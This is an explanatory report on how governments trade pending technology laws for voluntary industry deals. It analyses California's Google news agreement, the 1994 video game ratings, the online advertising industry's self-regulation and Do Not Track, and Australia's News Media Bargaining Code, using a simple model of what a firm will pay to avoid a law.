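# Trading a Pending Law for a Voluntary Deal with Technology Firms

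## How a pending law becomes a bargaining chip

In August 2024, California lawmakers shelved a bill that would have made Google pay news outlets for distributing their articles. In return, Google promised money for newsrooms and an artificial intelligence (AI) program over the next five years. ABC News' *Google agreed to pay millions for California news* reports that critics called the deal a textbook maneuver to avoid a fee, and that the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, called the money "better than zero."

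In this kind of deal, officials accept a promise from firms instead of passing a bill or applying a law. The pending law may be a bill before a legislature, a ballot measure awaiting a vote, or a statute that has passed but has not yet been applied to the firm. Governments have made such deals with technology companies over violent video games, online advertising, payments for news and, since 2023, the safety of the most capable AI systems.

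### Four forms of deal

Deals take four forms, which differ in how much law remains once the firm has made its promise.

The California legislature dropped the bill, leaving only the promise. The Markup, in *California tried to make Google pay news outlets* (2024), compared this to a fund that Google created in France more than a decade earlier, when publishers there were pressing for regulation.

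In 2021 Australia's parliament passed a code that can force a platform to bargain with news publishers. If the talks fail, the dispute goes to final-offer arbitration, in which each side names a price and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. The code binds a platform only after a minister designates that platform, and no minister has ever done so. Google and Facebook instead signed contracts to pay publishers.

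Canada's Online News Act of 2023 took effect. It allows the regulator to issue an exemption order that frees a platform from mandatory bargaining because the platform already pays. Google obtained one by agreeing to pay about $74 million a year into a fund, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deal reached in feud between California news outlets and Google* (2024).

In the remaining form, a president or prime minister, who cannot pass a statute alone, collects pledges from companies before legislators have finished a bill. In July 2023, for example, the White House secured voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies when Congress had passed none of the AI proposals it was debating.

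Only California dropped its bill for money, though reports on its deal tend to mention Australia and Canada alongside it. The Australian and Canadian parliaments passed their bills, so if payments stop in either country, officials can turn to an existing law, while California would have to start again with a new bill. Daniels (2012), drawing on the game theorist Thomas Schelling, gives a reason to think that an unused statute has value. Agencies hold some drastic powers that they hardly ever use, which Daniels calls "regulatory nukes," and they often gain from these "by pointing their weapons rather than firing them."

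### What a firm will pay

How much can officials get for a pending law? That depends on the firm's outside option, meaning what the firm can expect if there is no deal. Four quantities describe it:

- *p*, the chance that the law takes effect if there is no deal;
- *L*, the cost to the firm of complying with the law;
- *X*, the cost of exit, which means withdrawing the regulated service instead of complying;
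- *c*, the cost of fighting on (lobbyists, advertising, lawyers), which the firm bears whether it wins or loses.

Start from the end. If the law takes effect, the firm will either comply or leave, whichever is cheaper, so the law cannot cost it more than the smaller of *L* and *X*. Today the law is only a possibility, so its expected cost is that smaller number multiplied by *p*. Refusing a deal also means carrying on the fight, which adds *c*. The most a firm will pay for a deal is therefore

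*p* × min(*L*, *X*) + *c*.

A firm that dislikes risk would pay somewhat more, because a deal also buys certainty.

Suppose complying with a pending law would cost a firm 100 (say, in millions of dollars a year), the law has a 60 percent chance of taking effect, and fighting on would cost 5. If withdrawing the service would cost 30, the firm would do that rather than comply, and the most it would pay for a deal is 0.6 × 30 + 5 = 23. If withdrawing would cost 200, the firm would stay and comply, and its ceiling is 0.6 × 100 + 5 = 65. With the same law and the same odds, the firm that can leave cheaply will pay about a third as much. Raising the compliance cost from 100 to 500 would leave that firm's ceiling at 23, because it would still withdraw rather than comply.

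Firms therefore have reason to make leaving look like a small loss, while their opponents have reason to make it look ruinous. Google threatened to remove California news from its platform if the bill passed. Anya Schiffrin, a media scholar at Columbia University, disputed *X*, telling ABC News that Google could not leave news because it needs it. Firms also try to influence *p* by buying advertisements that they hope will reduce votes for a bill. A trade association to which Google belongs spent $5 million on ads against the California bill over two years, according to the Los Angeles Times.

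Officials can also refuse a deal and keep pushing for the law. Suppose every dollar that the law costs the firm goes to publishers, and that passing it would take effort and favors worth 5 to the officials' side. If the firm would stay and comply, fighting on is worth 0.6 × 100 − 5 = 55 to officials. Any payment between 55 and 65 then leaves both sides better off, and the width of that range equals what the two sides save by not fighting. If the firm would leave, the law would bring publishers no money and lose them readers, so officials do better with any payment. The most the firm will pay is then 23 and the least officials will accept is zero or lower, so the firm can push hard for the bottom of the range. A low cost of leaving therefore weakens the officials' position by lowering both limits.

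All of this describes the day the deal is signed. Afterwards the officials shelve the bill, its sponsors turn to other matters, and the groups that supported it gradually stop working together. In this example, *p* falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

| | Exit costs 30 | Exit costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling while the bill is live (*p* = 0.6) | 23 | 65 |
| Ceiling after officials shelve it (*p* = 0.2) | 11 | 25 |

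Suppose the firm with costly exit had promised 60 a year. Keeping the promise still costs 60, but breaking it now carries an expected loss of only 25, so the firm saves 35 by defaulting. If nobody has reintroduced a bill, the firm has nothing to fight, so *c* also drops out and the loss falls to 20. The promise was self-enforcing only while breaking it would bring the law back with roughly its earlier chance of passing.

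A firm in this position seldom needs to default outright. It can try to renegotiate or quietly deliver less than it promised, and a shortfall of a fifth is unlikely to revive a dead bill. But a firm may still honor the deal to protect its reputation, or because it expects to bargain with the same officials again. The formula omits these motives, so the real ceiling is higher where they are strong.

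After signing, officials' leverage depends on the chance that the law will take effect if the firm defaults, which they can influence. That chance is higher for a statute that needs only a minister's signature than for a bill that needs a new majority. A backstop, a legal duty that takes effect if the deal fails or lapses, brings it close to 100%. Officials can also collect the money early, before the chance falls. The Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, in *Assemblymember Wicks secures agreement with State, major tech companies* (2024), described front-loading $100 million into the first year as a goal but not a condition.

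### Who can enforce the promise

Once a firm no longer gains by keeping its promises, the legal instrument determines whether anyone can compel it to keep them.

A pledge is a public statement of what a firm intends to do. Because nobody has given anything for it in the sense that contract law requires, courts generally will not order the firm to perform or award damages if it does not. American law has a partial exception. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can sue a company that deceives consumers, and a pledge that misleads customers about what the firm does might give them a case. But a firm that openly abandons its pledge faces little risk of such a suit, because the offense is deception.

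The firm cannot hold officials to their half of the bargain either. The law professor Fred McChesney argued in *"Pay to Play" Politics Examined, with Lessons for Campaign-Finance Reform* (2002) that contracts with politicians are "extralegal," and that when a politician breaks one, no court will enforce it or award damages. McChesney was writing about private interests that pay for favors, but the same is true of a promise to drop a bill. Another legislator can introduce the same text the following year, and one legislature generally cannot bind the next.

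A contract binds its named parties, and any of them can sue over a breach, but in many deals the government is not one of them. Google and Facebook signed their Australian contracts with publishers. A publisher could sue for a missed payment, but the ministers whose law had pushed the companies to negotiate could not, and nobody had a right to a new contract when one expired. It can also be hard to tell whether a deal is a contract at all. Jaffer Zaidi, a Google vice president, described California's deal as a "framework agreement" in *Why the California Journalism Preservation Act is putting support of the news...* (2024), and Wicks's office called it a partnership. Neither term makes clear whether a newspaper could sue over an unpaid share.

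An exemption order is a regulator's decision under a statute in force. The regulator can attach conditions and withdraw the order if the platform breaks them. The platform then falls under the full duty, which in Canada means mandatory bargaining with arbitration at the end. Publishers cannot sue on the order as if it were a contract, but they can complain to the regulator and ask a court to review its decision. Breaking the conditions has a definite consequence for the firm, unlike breaking a pledge.

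A statute binds the firm without its consent and lasts until legislators repeal it or a court strikes it down. Its text determines whether a regulator, an attorney general or the injured party may enforce it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Journalism Preservation Act* (2024) explains that the state's bill would have given news outlets themselves two ways to seek payment from very large platforms. A statute is much weaker if it requires another step before it binds anyone. In Australia, publishers cannot demand arbitration under the code until a minister designates the platform, even if the platform bargains badly.

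### Governance or extortion

Political scientists and economists have described this practice in nearly opposite terms. Political scientists see it as a way of governing. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) starts from the observation that officials in technically complex fields rely on private actors to shape policy because those actors know more. "Hierarchy" here means the state's power to command. Firms that write and police their own rules do so in its shadow, aware that legislation may follow if they do a poor job, and this threat motivates them to regulate themselves well. On this view, a bill may achieve what its sponsors wanted even if it is shelved.

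The hypothesis requires the other side to believe that officials will carry out their threat. Meyer, a political scientist, tested that condition against the European industry that moves freight between ships, trains and trucks. The European Commission threatened to legislate, the threat seemed very credible, and public bodies had a fairly high degree of control over the private process. Self-regulation still did not develop as the theory predicted, which Meyer calls puzzling. One case cannot refute the hypothesis, but it shows that credibility is not enough. One possible reason is that the payment formula describes a single firm, while self-regulation needs a whole industry, and each member would like the others to bear the cost of avoiding the law.

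Héritier and Eckert see these deals as governance, but McChesney sees them as a racket. Economists call returns that firms obtain through politics "rents," and they usually describe firms as paying politicians to create them, for example through a tariff or a legal cartel. McChesney argued that many payments are instead a response to threats, in which politicians threaten to destroy income that a business has earned in the market and the business pays them to leave it alone. This is called rent extraction. His example is a tax of one dollar on a six-pack of beer, which would raise the price, cut sales and reduce what brewers earn above their costs. Brewers will pay up to the amount of that loss to prevent the tax. If the tax passes, the money goes to the treasury, and if brewers buy it off, the money goes to campaign funds. His ceiling on the payment is what the payment formula gives when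 the law is certain to pass, firms cannot exit and fighting the law costs nothing.

McChesney's *High Plains Drifters* (1998), written for a general audience, records the names politicians use for bills meant only to draw contributions from the people they would harm. In California these were "milker bills" or "juice bills," and in Illinois they were "fetcher bills." When Jim Leach, an Iowa congressman, proposed limits on speculation in financial futures in 1987, an Illinois colleague told him that the proposal was shaping up as a classic fetcher. One of the first representatives to defend the Chicago traders had received $24,500 from the industry's political committees. McChesney argues that the harm exceeds the money that changes hands, because executives spend time on lobbying and investors avoid assets that politicians can easily threaten. He still tolerates the practice, because where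 government already has the power to impose a harmful law, he would rather let firms buy their way out of it.

In both accounts, the threat works only if firms believe officials will pass the law, and McChesney accepts that politicians must sometimes pass the bad law to keep the next threat believable. The accounts differ over whether the officials ever wanted the law. *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (Elhauge, 2016) offers a relevant test, though it was devised for the law of duress, blackmail and unconstitutional conditions. Under this test, a threat to do something lawful is wrongly coercive only if it is contrived, meaning that the threatened act would not have happened had no threat been possible. A fetcher bill is contrived, since nobody would draft it without the prospect of payment. Wicks had pushed the California bill for two years and it had advanced with support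 from both parties, which suggests that it was not contrived. The test becomes hard to apply when a sponsor writes a bill in earnest and later keeps it alive mainly as leverage.

Rent extraction also fits the technology cases awkwardly because the money from the news deals goes to newsrooms rather than campaign funds, and the officials who struck those deals received public credit but no payment. The firm doesn't always look like the victim, either. "Google got off easy," Victor Pickard, a media policy scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told ABC News about California. Neither theory easily explains a deal that is too cheap, but the arithmetic does, since a low *p* or a low *X* is enough to produce one.

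### Wu's case for threats over rules

The best-known defense of official threats concerns agencies, not legislatures. In *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) challenged the common view among lawyers that an agency that makes threats is dodging the proper procedure for making rules. Wu used "threat" to mean a step, such as a warning letter, an official speech or a private meeting, that gives firms at least some notice that the agency may act against what they are doing. Wu argues that such threats suit a rapidly changing industry, when a technology or business model is new and the facts are still shifting. A formal rule made then rests on poor information, lasts a long time and invites years of litigation, while doing nothing gives up public influence over the industry just as it takes shape. Wu concedes that threats are much harder to justify in a settled industry.

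Wu's main example is a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms" of their users. The agency then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls, and the company settled and paid $15,000.

Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, treats the same episode as a warning. Madison River admitted nothing, and courts later found repeatedly that the FCC had no authority to impose rules of that type, so the threat got the company to obey a command the agency could not lawfully have given. More generally, Brito objects that Wu offers a false choice, because an agency that lacks facts can hold an inquiry, run workshops, or open a rulemaking and halt it if the case for a rule collapses. The FCC did open an inquiry, but three years after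 the speech. Threats can also reach people the agency has no evidence against. In 2010 the FTC wrote to 78 retailers about clothing sold as bamboo that might really be rayon, and the letter does not show that the agency knew any of them were mislabeling it.

Part of this objection doesn't apply when the threat is a bill, because a legislature has the power to pass the law it threatens and can drop the bill without giving reasons. But the concern about procedure remains. California's bill had a public text and a public hearing where opponents could testify, whereas Google and the lawmakers settled the deal in private, without the union that represents many of the journalists affected.

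In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, Cortez (2014) argues that uncertainty is a reason to experiment with the timing and enforcement of rules, but a weak reason to give up binding rules. Cortez would allow threats as a short-term step toward binding law, and contrasts two agencies that used them. The FCC first threatened internet providers, then turned its threats into regulations that it enforced. The Food and Drug Administration kept relying on threats to regulate software, which Cortez calls a long-term crutch.

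## Two early American deals: video game ratings and online advertising

In 1994 and again in 2000, American technology companies promised to regulate themselves while officials in Washington pressed for a law. Congress passed no law in either case. Video game publishers still use the rating system they built in 1994, but the online advertisers' program had only two full members left by late 2002.

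### A bill with a timer

In December 1993 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl began hearings on violent games such as *Mortal Kombat*, in which a fighter could tear out an opponent's spine. Two months later they introduced the U.S. Senate's *Video Game Rating Act of 1994* (1994), which would have given the industry one year to develop a voluntary system for warning buyers about violence and sex in games, and created a five-member commission to judge it. If the commission found the system adequate, it would report this to the president and shut down. Otherwise it could issue regulations requiring manufacturers and sellers to provide the information. The commission would expire at the end of 1996 in any case. The bill also exempted the companies' joint talks on ratings from antitrust law, which can make it risky for competitors to agree on common rules.

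The bill was a mild threat. The commission could have required labels, but it could not have banned a game or stopped a shop from selling one to a child, and its powers would have lasted less than two years. The payment formula therefore gives a low ceiling, because complying with the law would have cost publishers little more than the labels. The hearings may have worried publishers more than the bill did, because the publicity was bad and they sold mostly to families.

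Nintendo, Sega and ten other companies formed a trade association, which set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB). Under its system, a publisher submits material showing a game's most extreme content to three trained raters, who recommend one of five age categories, from "early childhood" to "adults only." "Mature," or M, means 17 and older. *Video Game Makers Unveil Consumer Rating System* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) reported that the association had spent more than $1 million developing the ratings, that each review would cost a publisher $500 and take about a week, and that the board could fine publishers who hid extreme material.

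The association presented the system at a Senate hearing on July 29, 1994. Lieberman said there that the senators would drop their proposals once the ratings were in place, according to Supermarket News' *Rating System Gets 2 Senators' Votes*. The senators were less pleased with a competing plan from the makers of personal computer software, who wanted to rate games from questionnaires that developers filled in. A representative of that group said its members did not want to answer to an organization controlled by companies with competing platforms. The senators wanted one system, and by 2000 the ESRB's symbols appeared on all console games and nearly all computer games.

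The House version of the bill had 19 cosponsors, and the last action on it was in May 1994, according to ProPublica's *H.R.3785*. Both versions lapsed when that Congress ended.

### What the publishers delivered

Six years later the FTC examined how the film, music and game industries marketed violent products to children. In its September 2000 report, the FTC called the game industry's rating system the most comprehensive of the three and found that publishers nearly always labeled their packages properly.

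Publishers had done much worse with a rule they adopted in 1995, which barred them from aiming advertisements at people too young for a game's rating. The promise they kept cost them $500 a game, but obeying this rule would have lost them customers. Of 118 violent M-rated games the FTC studied, publishers had targeted 83 at children under 17. Marketing plans for 60 of these games named under-17s as part of the audience, and for the other 23 the FTC inferred it from the magazines and television shows the publishers chose. One plan gave the target as men and boys aged 17 to 34 "due to M rating" but added that "the true target is males 12-34." The documents the FTC obtained showed no case of the industry fining anyone for breaking its rules.

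Shops had promised even less. In 1994 a Wal-Mart official said that asking every buyer for proof of age would probably be "cumbersome." For the 2000 report the FTC sent unaccompanied children aged 13 to 16 into 380 stores, and 85 percent of them bought an M-rated game. Even at four chains that restricted such sales, the children succeeded in 64 of 79 attempts. The FTC repeated the test for more than a decade.

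| Survey | Children aged 13–16 able to buy an M-rated game |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| 2005 | 42% |
| 2009 | 20% |
| 2010 | 13% |
| 2012 | 13% |

Part of the drop from 42 to 20 percent may come from a change in the stores the FTC sampled. Its survey for 2005 included 100 local and regional sellers, where 63 percent of the children managed to buy M-rated games, against 35 percent at national chains. Later surveys concentrated on chains. But the fall from 35 percent to 13 is still large, and other industries did not match it. In 2000, children could buy music with a warning label 85 percent of the time, the same rate as for M-rated games. In its survey for 2010, the FTC (2011) found that they still succeeded with music 64 percent of the time.

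### Why the ratings lasted

The labels survived mainly because retailers wanted them. Toys R Us and Wal-Mart, then the country's two largest video game sellers, announced in 1994 that they would stock only rated games. A publisher that skipped the ratings to save $500 would have lost its best shelf space, even with no law requiring ratings.

Politicians also kept returning to the subject. According to Game Developer, Lieberman, Kohl and a family advocacy group issued a report card in the late 1990s that gave publishers an A for adopting a voluntary system and Cs and Ds for much of the rest. At another Senate hearing in 2004, the ESRB's president defended its record in testimony the board has published as *Congressional Senate Testimony from ESRB President Patricia Vance*. After players found hidden sex scenes in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, a federal bill proposed penalties for shops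 that sold M-rated games to minors and an FTC investigation of the board. GameSpot's *US congress introduces new game-restriction bill* describes another bill that would have forced shops to check identification. Congress passed neither, but both gave the industry a reason to show progress.

The FTC's surveys made progress easy to show. In April 2011, while retailers were asking the Supreme Court to strike down a California law on game sales to minors, their trade association, EMA (2011), cited the latest figures as evidence that there was "no need for punitive government regulation."

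The Court struck down the California law two months later on free speech grounds, which made similar state laws very unlikely to survive. If fear of such laws had been the only thing keeping cashiers strict, sales to children should have started to rise. In the FTC's next survey, in spring 2012, the rate was again 13 percent. One year is a short test, but by then the ESRB had a standing council of retailers, and it says it sends its own undercover shoppers into stores twice a year.

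The council may explain why Target, in the same FTC survey, refused to sell an M-rated game in all 37 attempts but sold R-rated DVDs to 51 percent of the children who tried. The company could evidently stop such sales when it wanted to.

### The advertisers' promise of 2000

The online advertising deal concerned companies that most internet users had never heard of. An advertising network supplies banner ads on many unrelated websites. When a page loads, the network can put a small file called a cookie on the visitor's computer and read it on every other site it serves. Over time, the network builds a profile of what that person reads and buys. Visitors see only the website and may not know that the network exists.

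The FTC held a workshop on this practice in November 1999, where the largest networks announced they were forming the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) to write rules for themselves. Their bargaining position worsened in May 2000, when the FTC told Congress that online privacy in general needed legislation. The networks finished their principles that July.

Members promised to require the websites that carried their ads to disclose the profiling and let people refuse it. They would not add a person's name to browsing records they had collected anonymously unless that person agreed first. They would not use identifiable information about sexual behavior or sensitive medical or financial matters for profiling. An independent organization would check compliance, and if none was available within six months, members would submit to audits and publish the results.

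In *Online Profiling* (2000), the FTC praised the NAI's principles but still asked Congress for a law. NAI members had more than 90 percent of the industry's revenue, the FTC wrote, but only legislation could compel the rest to comply, and self-regulation could not deal with new entrants or "drop-outs from the self-regulatory program." The FTC proposed basic legal duties for every company, which a member could satisfy by following an approved industry code. It thought the NAI's principles would probably qualify. A network that left the NAI would still have had to meet the legal standard.

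Commissioner Orson Swindle dissented. He objected to regulating a whole industry because of a tenth of it that the majority could not identify, and he feared that calling for a law would remove companies' incentive to regulate themselves. The FTC soon stopped calling for a law, which tested his prediction.

### From twelve members to two

In October 2001 the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, said in *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference* that it was "too soon to conclude that we can fashion workable legislation" on online privacy. Muris promised to increase the agency's spending on privacy by half and to enforce the promises that companies had already made. Commissioner Sheila Anthony objected to the change, writing in *Statement of Commissioner Sheila Anthony on the Commissions Privacy Agenda* (2001) that the private sector as a whole "continues to fail to effectively self regulate."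 According to Government Technology's *FTC Chiefs New Privacy Agenda Attacked*, privacy groups added that the new policy would penalize companies that had already adopted fair practices, since their competitors would face no such costs.

The NAI kept no public list of former members. Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group, reconstructed the membership from archived copies of the NAI's website. *The Network Advertising Initiative* (Dixon 2007) counted full members, who had to follow the principles, and "associate" members, who did not have to.

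| Date | Full members | Associate members |
|---|---|---|
| November 2000 | 12 | 0 |
| November 2001 | 5 | 0 |
| November 2002 | 2 | 3 |
| November 2003 | 2 | 2 |
| November 2004 | 4 | 2 |
| November 2005 | 7 | 17 |
| November 2006 | 8 | 17 |
| August 2007 | 10 | 0 |

Dixon attributes the collapse to the disappearance of outside pressure. The NAI's director, Trevor Hughes, gave a different explanation. In ClickZ's *Behavioral Targeting Firms to Reassess Self-Regulation Rules*, he said that membership had fallen below four at the worst point of the dot-com crash, when many internet companies failed or merged.

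The dates partly support Hughes. By November 2001, eight of the twelve members listed a year earlier were gone and L90 had joined, leaving five. That was only a month after Muris's speech, though the administration had changed in January. Full membership also began to recover in 2004, when online advertising was growing again and the FTC had not yet returned to the subject. But the crash cannot explain the associate members. Two companies, 24/7 Media and L90, were full members in 2001 and associates in 2002, so they had survived the crash and still wanted to belong, but without the obligations of full membership. By 2005 there were more than twice as many associates as full members.

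The crash also doesn't explain what happened to enforcement. The NAI hired TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, to investigate complaints. In 2002 TRUSTe published how many complaints about NAI members it received and what many of them were about. From January 2003 it reported only the ones it had resolved. From January 2005 it gave a single monthly total, and after August 2006 it published nothing about the NAI at all. TRUSTe was itself an associate member of the NAI in 2005. Dixon found no public evidence that TRUSTe had ever conducted the audits that the principles required.

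The rules did not change for more than seven years. People could download an "opt-out cookie," a file instructing the networks not to profile their browser, but clearing their cookies deleted it. The opt-out cookie also had no effect on newer tracking files, such as those that Adobe's Flash video software stored in a separate folder. Dixon could not establish whether any NAI member used Flash files for tracking.

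Dixon wrote as a critic and submitted the work to the FTC in support of stronger rules. Some of the conclusions go further than the evidence, including the claim that the NAI never represented a majority of the industry. In 2000 the FTC had put the NAI's share of network advertising revenue above 90 percent, but Dixon meant the wider group of companies that target ads by behavior. An industry expert quoted in the report estimated in 2007 that about ten of at least 50 such companies were full members. But the membership figures come from the NAI's own pages, and Hughes did not dispute the low point in membership.

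### Scrutiny returns

Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour, in a statement published by the FTC (2009), credited a 2006 consumer complaint with reviving the agency's interest and, as a result, the industry's. The FTC scheduled a new public meeting on behavioral advertising for November 2007, and several companies joined the NAI or said they would. In December the staff of the FTC (2007) proposed its own principles, meant to encourage "more meaningful and enforceable self-regulation." On January 3, 2008, the NAI announced that it would revise its code. The Network Advertising Initiative's *NAI Announces 2008 Behavioral Advertising Principles Initiative* (2008) attributed the revision to the field's growth and changes in technology, not to the FTC.

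When the new code appeared in late 2008, the NAI had two dozen members, including Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and AOL. The New York Times, quoted in beSpacific's *The Network Advertising Initiative's Self-Regulatory Code of Conduct 2008*, reported that the group hoped to head off potential legislation. The NAI reported having 61 members in its comments on an FTC staff report from December 2010.

The FTC was still not satisfied. Jon Leibowitz, another commissioner, warned in 2009 that this could be the industry's "last clear chance" to show that self-regulation worked, as CDT's *Neither a Retreat Nor an Imprimatur* reported. Harbour complained that after years of discussion nobody could measure whether the industry's efforts were effective. The wave of new members suggests that Swindle had the incentive backwards, since companies paid more attention to their own rules when officials were talking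 about imposing some.

### Do Not Track

In October 2007 ten privacy and consumer groups asked the FTC for stronger protection against tracking. The World Privacy Forum's *Public Comments* (2007) lists their request under the name Do Not Track. The name echoed the national Do Not Call list, which Muris had proposed in the same 2001 speech that put off privacy legislation. The FTC had the legal authority to make telemarketers obey that list, which opened in 2003, but it had no comparable authority over advertising networks.

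Do Not Track became a browser setting that sent a short signal with every page request to show that the user did not want to be tracked. In February 2012, at a White House event, the advertising industry's main coalition promised that its members would honor such a setting. Bills that would have made this compulsory were then before Congress, but none passed. Soon after the event, Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would send the signal by default, and the coalition said it would not require members to honor a setting that users had not chosen themselves.

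Keeping the promise cost little when only a few privacy-minded people changed the setting, but it had become expensive. Meanwhile, the World Wide Web Consortium, which writes technical standards for the web, had convened companies and privacy advocates to decide what a site that received the signal must do, but they could not agree on what counted as tracking. The coalition left the group in September 2013, and the consortium closed it in 2019 without a finished standard. Websites could generally ignore the signal, though browsers could still send it.

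### When breaking a code becomes deception

The FTC can also sue for deception when a company publicly claims to follow an industry code and then breaks it. The agency normally cannot impose a fine for a first offense of this kind. It can obtain an order forbidding further misstatements, and a company that breaches the order can face civil penalties.

Google went through both stages. The FTC alleged that when Google launched its social network Google Buzz, it used Gmail users' private information despite having told them it would use that information only for Gmail. Google settled in October 2011 under an order that barred it from misrepresenting how it collected information, how much control users had over that information, or its membership in, or compliance with, any privacy program.

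The FTC soon accused Google of breaching the order. Apple's Safari browser blocked most third-party cookies by default, and Google had told Safari users that this setting would block its advertising cookie. According to the FTC, Google got around the setting for several months in 2011 and 2012 by using an exception in Safari to place one temporary cookie, which then let in its other advertising cookies.

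The FTC's complaint used both parts of the order. The assurance to Safari users was false, which breached the part about collection and control. Google had also said that it belonged to the NAI and followed its code, which required members to post notice of how they collected data. The FTC alleged that Google broke the code by not telling Safari users about the cookies, so its claim to follow the code was false and breached the order's ban on misstating compliance. Bloomberg Law's *The FTC v. Google Saga* called this use of the NAI code novel. Facebook accepted the same kind of term in its own FTC settlement, according to JD Supra.

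Google paid $22.5 million, then the largest penalty for violating an FTC order, and denied liability. It told reporters that the FTC was relying on a 2009 help page written before Apple changed how Safari handled cookies, and that the cookies had collected no personal information, according to Next TV's *Google Settles FTC Safari Complaint With Record Civil Penalty*. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog asked the judge to reject the settlement as too small, arguing that the maximum penalty could exceed $3 billion. The judge approved it in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Approving Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Civil Penalty Judgment* (2012), noting that the complaint did not allege financial harm to consumers or significant revenue for Google.

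Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether breaking the NAI code breached the order. Enforcing the code through deception law also depends on someone discovering the violation. Consumer Watchdog (2011) asked the FTC to investigate eight NAI members for tracking people who had opted out, and it could do so only because a Stanford security laboratory had studied what the companies' systems did. The networks that left the NAI in 2001 and 2002 could not be held to its principles under deception law once they stopped claiming to follow them.

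### What differed

The game publishers' promise was cheaper to keep than the advertising networks'. A label cost $500 and left the game unchanged, and most games carried ratings that did not restrict their audience much. The networks used profiling to make their ads worth more, so they lost a little revenue each time someone opted out. The publishers' marketing plans from the 1990s show that they were no more honest than the networks.

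It was also easier to check whether game publishers had kept their promises than whether advertising networks had. Anyone could look for a label on a box, and the FTC could send 14-year-olds into shops and count how many were able to buy games rated for older players. Neither consumers nor the FTC could see what an advertising network did with a profile, and the one body with regular information about complaints gradually stopped publishing it.

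Game publishers also had more to lose by leaving their deal, because Wal-Mart would not stock unrated games, while a network that left the NAI kept its customers. Websites could have enforced the principles by refusing ads from networks that did not follow them, but they earned money from the ads and had little reason to volunteer. The deal instead had the networks promise to make the websites post notices. Only a law could have penalized networks for leaving, which is why the FTC had asked for one in 2000.

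## Australia's news payments: a law passed in 2021 and never applied

The American deals produced no law. Australia's parliament did pass one, the News Media Bargaining Code, in February 2021, but no minister has applied it to a company. Google and Facebook still paid publishers, to avoid having it applied to them. Facebook stopped paying after three years, and in August 2026 parliament passed a second law to fix the first.

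The code grew out of an inquiry into digital platforms that the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) finished in 2019. Rod Sims, then the ACCC's chair, recalled the reasoning behind the code in The Guardian's *Three ways Australia can stop tech giants from walking away from journalism* (2025). He said Google and Facebook were benefiting significantly from news without paying for it, and that publishers needed to appear on both services, while either service could do without any one publisher. The ACCC recommended that the two sides first try to negotiate payment voluntarily. Those talks failed, which Sims attributes to the platforms' bargaining power, and in April 2020 the government told the ACCC to draft a mandatory code.

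### How the code would work

Before designating a platform, a minister must consider whether it has far more bargaining power than Australian news businesses. If the platform were designated, any news business on an official register could demand talks with it about payment. To register, an outlet must pass tests of its content, Australian audience and professional standards, as the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2026) explains.

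If the two sides could not agree, a panel would set the price by final-offer arbitration. If the panel thinks a fair price for a publisher's news is A$40 million, a publisher that demands A$100 million will probably lose to a platform that offers A$30 million, because the platform's offer is closer to the panel's figure. A publisher that asked for A$45 million would probably win. (One Australian dollar was worth about 71 US cents in August 2026.) Each side therefore has a reason to make an offer near the price it expects the panel to think fair, and once the offers are close, the parties may as well settle. Economists writing for VoxEU liked this procedure because it uses the parties' private information and leaves the arbitrator little discretion.

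A designated platform would also have to warn publishers before changing its ranking methods in ways that would significantly affect their traffic, and could not punish outlets for using the code. The compliance cost *L* in the payment formula therefore included more than the payments. Publishers in every other country could also have cited an arbitrated price for news in search results.

### February 2021

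Google was the first to threaten to leave. On January 22, 2021, Mel Silva, who ran its Australian business, told a Senate committee that Google would have no real choice but to withdraw its search engine from the country if the bill passed unchanged. Prime Minister Scott Morrison replied that Australia did not respond to threats. Microsoft soon offered its own search engine, Bing, as a replacement, which made a withdrawal look more bearable for Australians and more expensive for Google.

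Google then began to sign contracts, and the dispute came to a head in less than two weeks:

- **February 15.** Seven West Media, a broadcaster that also owns 21 publications, announced a deal with Google. Its chairman, Kerry Stokes, credited the proposed code, according to Magzter's *Major Australian media company strikes Google news pay deal*.
- **February 17.** Rupert Murdoch's News Corp announced a three-year deal with Google, and the House of Representatives passed the bill.
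- **February 18.** Facebook stopped Australians from seeing or sharing news. It also stripped the pages of health departments, emergency services and charities, which it later restored.
- **February 23.** Treasurer Josh Frydenberg announced amendments to the bill, and Facebook agreed to bring news back.
- **February 25.** Parliament gave the amended bill its final approval.
- **February 26.** News returned to Facebook, which announced preliminary agreements with three small publishers. It reached a deal with News Corp in March.

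Google paid publishers through News Showcase, a separate product in which they select and package their own stories. James Meese, a media scholar at RMIT University in Melbourne, told Fortune (2021) that some companies were reportedly earning more from these deals than they had expected from the code. Google had a good reason to overpay, since the contracts let it avoid paying publishers for Search itself. Meese thought the government might tacitly accept this because it did not want Google Search to leave Australia.

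Facebook won changes to the text of the law. Before designating a platform, a minister would have to consider whether it had already contributed significantly to Australian journalism through commercial deals, and give a month's notice. Two months of mediation would come before any arbitration. A platform could pay publishers different amounts without breaching the ban on discrimination. In the payment formula, *p* fell for any platform with enough contracts, and the month's notice gave other platforms time to sign more.

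The block also showed officials how much Facebook would lose by dropping news. Google had only threatened to leave, which would have meant giving up its main business in Australia. Facebook dropped news for eight days and kept the rest of its service running. The block damaged Facebook's reputation, but it convinced officials that the company would do the same again.

### What the contracts were worth

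The contracts are confidential, so all figures for them are estimates. The Nightly, whose owner, Seven West Media, had signed one of the deals, put their total at about A$200 million a year in *News media bargaining code*. The trade magazine B&T gave the same total, about A$130 million from Google and A$70 million from Meta, Facebook's parent company. Sims uses a higher figure, A$250 million a year, and attributed about 70 percent of it to Google in *Three ways Australia can stop tech giants from walking away from journalism*.

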